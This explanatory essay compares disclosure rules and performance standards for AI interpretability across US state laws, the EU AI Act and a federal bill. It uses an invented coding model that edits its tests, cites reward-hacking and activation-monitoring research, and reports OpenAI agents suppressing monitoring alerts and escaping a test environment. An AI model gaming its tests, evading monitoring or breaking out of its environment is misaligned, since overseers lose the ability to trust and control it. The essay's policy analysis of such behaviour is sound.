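# Disclosure rules and performance standards for AI interpretability

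## What the two kinds of rule are

Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal computations to explain or predict what the model does. The field exists because a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, builds a modern AI model from data, and the result is usually too large to read. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) compares a loan-scoring formula with four parameters, which an analyst can easily understand and correct, to language models with billions or trillions of parameters.

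A law can deal with interpretability in two main ways. A *disclosure rule* requires a developer to report which interpretability methods it used, how, and with what result, but sets no level that the result must reach. A *performance standard* requires the developer to produce evidence that meets a stated level, by whatever method it chooses. A developer whose interpretability work found nothing useful can comply with a disclosure rule by reporting that, but would breach a performance standard. Most of the law now in force for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) relies on disclosure, although several proposals from 2026 would have someone judge the results.

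### What researchers can see inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. A developer can record all of them, but working out what they mean is hard. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines a *feature* as a property that the activations encode and that people can recognise. One example of such a property is that the open file is a test file.

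*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reason: a model can pack many rarely active features into fewer dimensions, though this causes some interference between them. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry is only a candidate feature until someone tests it.

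A *circuit* is a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Features describe what a model represents at one point in the computation. A circuit also shows how components in different layers combine that information to produce the behaviour, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats circuits as the step from description to mechanism.

Two tools matter most for what follows. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. It doesn't change the model, so it can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses. *Ablation* means switching off or replacing part of a model's internals to see whether a behaviour changes. It tests whether that part causally affects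 the behaviour, but only for the kinds of input the researchers used. It also rests on assumptions that researchers do not always state. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in the field, lists several for activation patching, a closely related method in which researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. One is that the intervention does not activate a normally inactive parallel circuit that does the same job.

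### A coding model that edits its tests

Suppose a developer sells a coding model. A customer gives it a buggy program and a set of tests, which are small checks that the program should pass once the bug is fixed. The model usually fixes the program, but in 12% of tasks it edits the tests instead, and the broken program passes. The developer and all its figures are invented.

Real models do cheat in this way. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives the deletion of failing tests as an example, and measures such cheating with coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. No honest solution can pass, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate. The effect of a rule depends on what it counts as cheating. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a second language model labels each edit, and its instructions cover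 both tampering with tests and writing code that recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers. If a rule covered only edits to test files, the invented developer could bring its 12% down to zero with a model that had switched to writing such code.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers can find the relevant mechanisms. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), removing a set of internal directions (patterns in the activations) lowered a coding model's rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. When the researchers removed directions connected with coding success as a control, accuracy fell to 0.44. They do not present the result as a complete fix, because removing the first set also suppressed some honest behaviour and increased the number of ordinary failures.

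### Four ways to regulate, and where disclosure fits

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) sorts regulation into four main methods, drawing on work by the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese and co-authors. The methods are easiest to tell apart by what the regulator can punish. A prescriptive rule specifies the method or technology to use, and the offence is to depart from it. Under licensing, the offence is to operate without authorisation. Performance-based regulation specifies a result but not how to achieve it, and the offence is to miss the result. A management-based rule requires a firm to write its own plan for handling a risk and follow it, and the offence is to have no plan or to ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* studies this last method in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and says its attraction is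 that it leaves firms free to choose how they reach a public goal.

Disclosure is not on the list, but the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* helps to place it. The framework classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one component of a problem or the whole problem. A disclosure rule commands a means, though a minimal one, because the only act it requires is reporting.

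For the coding model, the filings might read as follows.

| Rule | What the developer files (invented) | What the regulator can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | "We used probes before release and found some signs of test editing." | A missing or false report |
| Prescriptive rule | "We trained the type of sparse autoencoder named in the regulation, on the layers it names." | Use of another method, or of none |
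| Management-based rule | "Our plan lists test editing as a risk. We probe every model for it, and the head of safety signs before release. Here are the records." | The lack of a plan, or a departure from it |
| Performance standard | "Disabling this mechanism cuts the behaviour from 12% to under 1% on unseen tasks, and an outside analyst obtains the same." | A result short of the level |

In the 2026 version of their article, Hadfield and Clark classify almost all Western AI regulation so far as management-based. This is consistent with the prevalence of disclosure rules in frontier AI law, because a statute can require a developer both to publish its plan and to follow it. They object that the plans don't have to meet any minimum technical requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to adopt objectives such as "explainability" and document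 its progress towards them, but the business decides what the word means in practice. They contrast this with Canada's rules for soft toys, under which a toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written an equivalent test for explanations of neural networks. Interpretability researchers Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that their field still lacks agreed standards of success. A legislature that wanted a performance standard for interpretability therefore could not simply adopt an existing one.

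A rule can be specific or vague whether it commands a means or an end. "Developers must understand why their models tamper with tests" commands an end, but no one could say when a developer had reached it. A disclosure rule can be very exact about what the report must contain. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with high-level principles under close oversight, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and making the rules more specific over time.

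### The steps from a report to a fixed level

A legislature can move from the top row of the table to the bottom one in stages. It can first require a developer to report a practice, then to follow the practice it reported, then to let an outsider judge whether the practice is good enough, and finally to meet a fixed level.

The same sentence in a report can describe very different work. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested a monitor that reads activations for signs of cheating in three families of model. It compared the monitor's results with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers, using the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On models trained to cheat, the monitor scored 0.96 for the Llama family and 0.78 for Qwen. A developer with either result, or a much worse one, could truthfully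 report "We used probes before release." A more demanding disclosure rule could require the scores, but it would still set no minimum. It could also require the assumptions behind any causal claim, which *Position* already urges researchers to disclose.

The next step is to hold the developer to its published commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent party can check whether a company complies with its safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. The paper covers voluntary reviews, but the same check could support a legal duty. A thorough reviewer of the coding developer would interview staff, inspect the codebase and confirm that someone ran the probes on every release. In the least demanding version the paper outlines, the reviewer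 looks only at structural material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the public learns only that a review took place. Even a thorough review is limited because the developer writes the commitments and can choose ones that are easy to keep.

An adequacy review, as Homewood and colleagues use the term, goes further and examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is sufficient for the risk. The reviewer would want to know whether the probe catches forms of test editing that were absent from its training data, and what the developer does when the probe fires. This takes judgement, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Schuett and colleagues nonetheless assume that regulators are better placed to assess company practices in this way than to write detailed rules. If that is right, it is a reason to stop at this step for now. They list it as an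 assumption and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable for someone who rejects it.

A fixed level still requires judgement, but the judgement is made earlier, when somebody drafts the standard. For a standard such as "under 1% on unseen tasks", the drafters must decide who selects the tasks and which edits count. They also need to limit side effects, since an ablation that left the model unable to write to any file would sharply reduce test editing. In the experiment with the 26-point drop, the researchers checked for side effects by measuring coding accuracy before and after the ablation, and by comparing the ablation with the removal of random and unrelated directions.

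Replication by an outsider needs similar care. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require direct access to a model's weights and activations, so an outside analyst usually needs the developer's cooperation. Even with access, the analyst may not find the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* discusses how circuits for a single task are not unique when researchers define them over components such as attention heads, and leaves open whether the same is true of circuits built from features. Two careful teams could therefore name different parts of the network and both be right. It seems more sensible to require the outsider to disable the mechanism the developer identified and obtain the same drop in the behaviour, on tasks the developer did not choose.

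### Safety of the model, quality of the explanation

A performance standard could govern two different things, and proposals do not always distinguish them. One is the safety of the model. For the coding developer, such a standard might limit test editing by the released model to fewer than 1% of unseen tasks. The developer could meet it without examining any activations, either by retraining the model or by locking the test files so that the model cannot write to them. Interpretability is then optional evidence, useful where the developer doubts that its tasks cover the situations that matter.

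The other is the quality of the explanation. A standard for this might require the developer to identify the mechanism behind test editing, use it to predict which unseen tasks will trigger the behaviour, and show that disabling the mechanism has the predicted effect. A developer could pass and still sell a model that edits tests 12% of the time, because it can explain a fault without removing it. A legislature that wants a safe model as well as a tested explanation has to require both.

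In the National Academies' terms, explanation is an end for the researcher but only a means for someone concerned with safety. From the safety side, an explanation standard therefore resembles a prescriptive rule, because it lets the developer choose among interpretability methods but requires using one. Whether this requirement is justified depends on the behaviour in question. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, and that no one can fully establish this without interpretability. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. These points are compatible because the benchmark measures how well methods change behaviour, while the argument is about verifying what the model optimises for. Test editing leaves a trace in the files, so a count of how often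 it happens probably gives a customer most of the information she needs. The case for an explanation standard is stronger where a model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

### Explanations for people and evidence for regulators

Some laws already use the language of explanation for another purpose. The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, while the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Hadfield and Clark describe both duties in their survey. The two have little in common beyond their vocabulary, since someone whose loan application fails wants to know which facts counted against her and how to contest the outcome, while the authorities are interested in the system as a whole.

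In the coding model example, the customer and the regulator need different explanations. A customer who finds an altered test wants to know which check changed and whether the program is still broken. A drop from 12% to under 1% across thousands of other people's tasks doesn't help her. A clear account of her case doesn't show the regulator how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it, and it may not describe the model's computation. The model can produce a fluent reason for its edit on request, and *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes such plausible verbal rationales from explanations in terms of internal variables and causal pathways. The customer can check the stated reason against the file. To find out why the model edits tests at all, a regulator needs someone to intervene on the mechanism and measure the effect.

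## What disclosure laws ask of developers and regulators

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that governments should start by making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies would learn from each other, and outsiders could see which of them behaved more responsibly. He expected this to encourage a "race to the top". Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI models, with a high chance of finding a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. But he argued that the practice was too undeveloped for a law to require such scans, "at least at this stage", and that it wasn't even clear what a law should require companies to do.

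This argument against setting a standard holds only while the science is immature. Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Elsewhere in the essay he bet, more cautiously, that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If Anthropic meets its goal, the argument would no longer hold at about the time the New York and Illinois laws take effect, in January 2027, but on the longer estimate it could hold for most of a decade. Amodei also thought very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he looked to controls on chip exports to China, rather than to disclosure, for extra time. Anthropic changed its position on regulation in 2026.

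### From a proposal to three state laws

In July 2025 Anthropic offered legislators a two-page text, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. It would require a covered company to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, publish a system card (the report that accompanies a new model), and certify its own compliance. In an accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Neither document mentions interpretability, although Amodei had proposed disclosing it about three months earlier.

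California enacted the first of the three state laws that September. *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 is partly a management-based rule because it requires a large developer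 to follow its own framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter, but after negotiations with the governor, the legislature replaced its contents with a text close to California's in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In New York, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten topics, while in California it must describe only how it "approaches" them. A dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services receives the filings, and the large developers pay its costs. The office can also make rules, including additional reporting requirements.

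Illinois added an audit requirement when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Act as a move from transparency to verification. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor who has no financial interest in it and can draw on technical experts in frontier model safety. The audit is fairly narrow. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a compliance review, not an adequacy review, so the auditor would not have to check whether a probe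 the developer promised to use detects anything.

California and New York both considered requiring third-party checks but dropped the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. New York's version met fierce opposition and was also dropped.

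| Text | Who checks | What counts as a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | The company certifies itself; an attorney general can act | Material violations, including deliberately false or materially misleading statements about compliance | No amount set; 30 days to put a violation right |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services receives filings; only the Attorney General can sue | A missing or deficient document, a materially false or misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a departure from the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
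| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The new office receives filings; the Attorney General can sue | As in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| SB 315, from January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 | A yearly independent auditor; the state emergency agency receives filings; only the Attorney General can sue | As in California, plus failure to obtain the audit | As in New York |

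None of the three laws mentions interpretability. They cover it only through general duties to describe assessments, and the closest provision is the tenth topic of the framework, which all three share. This topic covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". If a developer examines activations as part of its assessment of that risk, it must summarise the assessment and its results. But developers can comply fully without examining their models' internals, and they don't have to disclose that they haven't done so. New York's office could probably close this gap without new legislation, because its rulemaking power extends to further reports that would help safety and transparency.

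### One filing, from the developer's desk to the regulator

The hypothetical coding developer would not have to report that its model edits tests for ordinary customers. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But suppose the developer is large and uses the same model to write its own software, including the programs that monitor other models. A model that edits tests might then weaken a safeguard without anyone noticing. The developer therefore writes in its framework, "Before wide internal use, we probe each model for signs of test tampering." Once it publishes that commitment, it is legally required to follow it.

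A researcher trains the probe and tries it on 200 tasks in which the model is known to have edited the tests, and it flags 120. She records the 60% detection rate and the number of false alarms in a memo, and the head of safety approves internal use on condition that people review a sample of the model's changes. A policy writer reduces the memo to one line: "We probed the model for test tampering and found limited signs." A lawyer compares the line with the framework and checks it for trade secrets. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets and security, provided the developer explains them as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. But the law requires only a summary, so the 60% rate may never appear in the document, and then there would be nothing to redact.

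The line then goes into the public system card and the confidential quarterly summary. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read the summary, and the public records law does not apply to it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the quarterly summaries. It also expressly allows the Office to forward incident reports and employees' reports to other authorities, but has no such provision for the summaries, even though only the Attorney General can sue. New York's law is better designed here because its office may forward the summaries and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

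Officials can confirm in minutes that the report exists, but they need the memo and logs behind it to check whether it is true and whether the developer followed its framework. SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand those records. An employee might report a violation, and the Act protects staff whose jobs cover safety risks when they do so. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. CSIS notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower protections. Officials can also open a formal investigation. At the end of September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In Illinois, the auditor will see unredacted material, but the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the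 auditor's report.

Even an official who obtained the memo would find no violation in it. The developer promised to probe the model and did so, and none of the laws sets a minimum detection rate. The result could matter only if the developer had claimed more than it knew, for example by saying that its probe "reliably detects" tampering. That claim might be materially misleading, but all three laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A cautious lawyer therefore has reason to prefer "we probed the model" to a statement that gives a detection rate.

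It can also be hard to settle whether a developer followed its framework. The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently over long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. The company accepted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had no definitive way to assess such autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court could decide what the wording meant, but SB 53 sets no standard for judging the proxy tests, which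 probably matter more to public safety than the wording does.

### How many people the work needs

None of the three laws specifies how many staff a developer needs, so this estimate starts from the duties. A large developer that releases five frontier models a year might spend four person-weeks on each transparency report, two on each quarterly summary, ten on the yearly revision of the framework, and fourteen a year on incident reporting and the employees' channel combined. The total is 52 person-weeks, or a little over one full-time post at 44 working weeks a year. Legal review might double it. Two or three people could therefore handle the paperwork, if they included a lawyer, a writer who understands model evaluations and a safety researcher who can vouch for the summaries. The tests cost far more, but no disclosure law requires the developer to run a particular one.

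If there were eight such developers, the regulator would receive eight frameworks, 40 transparency reports and 32 quarterly summaries a year. Checking them for completeness at one day per document would take 80 days, well under half of one official's year. Comparing them with each other, at a week for each framework and report and two days for each summary, would take 304 days, or about 1.4 full-time posts. Incident reports can arrive at any time, and New York and Illinois require them within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), so the office would need perhaps four or five people to provide cover. They would have to include investigators, lawyers and at least one person able to notice when a technical summary is evasive, and a contested case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could occupy all of them.

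The Illinois audits will take more labour than the state's own reading of the documents. A team of four auditors working for three months would spend one person-year on each developer, or eight person-years in all.

To check whether the probes work, two interpretability researchers might need a month to repeat one developer's trial on new tasks. With one probe for each of the 40 releases, the total is 80 person-months, or nearly seven full-time posts. The researchers would also need computing power and access to the models' activations, and none of the three laws gives the regulator a right to that access. All these figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it is more certain that testing probes would take more staff than reviewing disclosures. This is part of the appeal of disclosure, since a state can run such a regime with a small office and without competing with AI companies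 for scarce researchers.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Amodei's argument depends on companies being able to learn from one another's filings. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the line about the coding model. The memo would be more useful, since it records how the researcher trained the probe and how often it failed, but the developer may well regard those details as trade secrets. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", and told competitors who disliked this to invest in it too. This rivalry might well produce a race, but it also gives the leader a reason to publish less. A law could counter this by specifying what a summary must contain. For now, Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would help outsiders compare them, but it doesn't require detection rates or any other specific measure.

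Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that transparency alone is not enough, and calls SB 53 a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. The Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also sets no minimum for the commitments, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new framework. In the coding example, the developer could delete the sentence about probes, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and stop probing.

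Anthropic's main reply is that standards written now would soon be obsolete. It adds that disclosure would give policymakers evidence about whether they need further regulation, and that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish voluntarily. The obsolescence argument is strong against a statute that fixes a particular test, but weaker against the federal law that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, which would give an agency the power to set and revise standards. The protection against withdrawal also doesn't yet cover interpretability, because a company whose framework makes no promise about it can stop publishing such work without breaking any of the three laws.

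The newer state laws address part of the objection. Illinois provides for a yearly compliance check, and New York's office can update the reporting requirements, but neither law sets a minimum standard. New York's original bill included one. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendment removed both requirements.

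Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state thus used OpenAI's disclosure in its case against the company, much as supporters of disclosure would hope. Yet the complaint also alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI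 replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and was working constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations, but more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, the state evidently felt that it lacked facts it needed.

The wording of SB 53 may be part of the reason. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An intrusion that hurt nobody would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show that catastrophic risk was materially greater. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could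 bypass a third party's security controls, a duty that would go beyond disclosure.

### The burden on small developers

Others think disclosure laws already require too much. Matt Perault, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *AI Model Facts*, argues that the burden falls hardest on start-ups. Penalties for inaccurate or incomplete reports make compliance expensive, because a company has to be sure it has made no errors. A large company may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not have one. Different rules in 50 states would add to the burden, and Perault expects the industry to become more concentrated as a result.

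He was writing about disclosure proposals in general, and the three state laws largely avoid this problem. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. A company that trains a frontier model but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The short fact sheet Perault proposes as an alternative to the mandates he criticises would also include the release date and supported languages. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers. The laws share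 most of their wording, so one framework can probably serve all three states.

The revenue threshold may exempt too many companies. A well-funded company could spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before selling anything, and it would not have to publish a framework. Anthropic had suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, and the spending threshold would cover such a company.

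Perault's constitutional objection applies to companies of any size. US courts readily accept compelled commercial disclosures only if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Perault cites two federal appeals court decisions against California laws, one that required assessments of the risk that children would encounter harmful material online and one that required social media companies to report on their content moderation. He argues that requiring developers to predict the future risks of AI likewise forces them to express a view on a disputed question. A duty to report interpretability results could compel a statement of fact, such as "The probe flagged 120 of 200 known cases", or a judgement, such as "the model poses little risk of evading oversight". A legislature that wanted to name interpretability in a disclosure law would therefore face less constitutional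 risk if it required the method, the number of cases and the error rates, which are also the details a competitor or regulator would find most useful.

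## Laws and bills that judge the result

Some laws and bills go beyond reporting and set a standard for the result. Several require explanations when a computer system helps make a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Others, most of them still proposals, concern the risk that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. A company could comply with any of them without studying its model's activations, though the reasons differ.

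### Explanation duties in the EU AI Act

Suppose a bank in Spain buys a machine-learning system that scores loan applications. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so Article 13 requires the system's developer to make its operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The bank is the deployer, and Article 86 lets an applicant it turns down ask it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system should optimise for and the relevance of its parameters (point 2(b)), as well as the technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs (point 2(e)).

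Articles 13 and 86 require an outcome but give no way to measure it. A developer could, for example, show 100 loan officers a set of scores with explanations, include 20 scores that it knows to be wrong, and count how many of the errors the officers catch. The Act requires no such trial and sets no pass mark, so a system whose users catch four of the 20 errors isn't clearly worse in law than one whose users catch 16.

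Annex IV is closer to a disclosure rule, because the developer only has to write the description. For the "relevance of the different parameters", a developer will probably describe input factors such as income, or broad parts of the system, because nobody can state the relevance of each parameter in a model that has billions of them. Researchers have tried to answer Annex IV's questions with circuits in at least one experiment, but the Act doesn't require this.

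For credit scoring, the developer assesses its own compliance before sale. National authorities can check later, with access to the documentation, the training data and, in limited circumstances, the source code. The missing level could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Delays to these standards were a main reason for the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 86 relies on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably cover few systems before then.

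The bank's supplier can meet all these duties without interpretability. A simple points formula is largely understandable as written. With a complex model, the supplier can vary one input at a time and record how the score changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

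The commentary also describes how a lender can select the reasons. The lender can take the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, average their points on each factor, and find where the rejected applicant fell furthest below those averages. If the averages are 60 points for length of credit history, 50 for use of existing credit and 40 for income, and the applicant received 20, 45 and 38, her shortfalls are 40, 5 and 2, so the main reason is her short credit history. A lender can instead compare her with the average of all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

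This is closer to a performance standard for explanations than anything in the EU AI Act. The lender chooses the method, and an examiner with the scoring model and a sample of files can run the reference calculation and compare the answers. But the calculation needs separate points for each factor, and a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs doesn't produce them. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its own model as an excuse. It also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if it wasn't the real one.

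In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so a lender or an advocate would be unwise to base a case on a circular alone. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which that notice did not repeal.

The approach would be hard to extend to the coding model. A loan decision has a score to explain and a list of factors, and regulators can agree on what a correct explanation looks like. Nobody has a comparable list for why a model edits its tests.

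### Why the EU Code of Practice leaves the method open

The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to at least state-of-the-art model evaluations. The chapter's examples include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A developer can do all of these by observing the model's behavior. Transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a model writes on the way to an answer, is given as an example of an emerging safeguard. It comes closer to interpretability, but this text is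 still an output that a monitor can read without access to the activations.

The Code doesn't prescribe interpretability because it centres on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A signatory defines its own risk tiers, estimates where its model falls, allows a safety margin and decides whether to proceed. External evaluators usually take part, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for information or evaluate the model itself. The Code mostly leaves methods to the developer, and a duty to use interpretability would have departed from that while researchers still disagree about which methods work. The state-of-the-art commitment could still, in effect, require interpretability later. If probes became the accepted way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested, a signatory that ignored them would struggle to call its evaluations state of the art.

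### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than any other American bill towards judging a model's risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. Its central phrase, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", means mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match those in the state laws, and its list of catastrophic incidents includes a model evading its developer's control.

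The bill contains no formula, but on a natural reading a model passes when

Σ pᵢBᵢ > Σ qⱼHⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of a benefit worth Bᵢ, and qⱼ is the probability of a catastrophe that costs Hⱼ. Take the coding developer that uses its model to write monitoring programs. Suppose the expected benefits are $40 billion, and the only foreseeable catastrophe is that the model weakens the monitoring and a later attack causes $2 trillion of damage. The break-even probability is 2%. A reviewer who thinks the probability is 1% would pass the model, and one who thinks it is 3% would fail it.

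Probably no existing evaluation can tell those two probabilities apart with much confidence. Unlike a fixed ceiling, the legal test also allows more risk from more useful models, since doubling the benefits to $80 billion would raise the break-even point to 4%. The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against revenue.

Interpretability could help a reviewer narrow the estimate. If disabling the mechanism behind test editing also stopped the model from weakening monitoring programs, the reviewer would have some reason to expect a safeguard aimed at that mechanism to work. But the developer could lower the same probability by denying the model write access to the monitoring code, and would get equal credit under the bill. Interpretability doesn't appear in the definition or the licensing rules.

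The developer's size determines who applies the test. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. This is similar to the Illinois audit, but here federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, also needs an outside judgement on whether its mitigation is acceptable. A developer with revenue of $50 million or less is in neither group, however much it spends on AI.

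### Licensed verifiers and what they could lose

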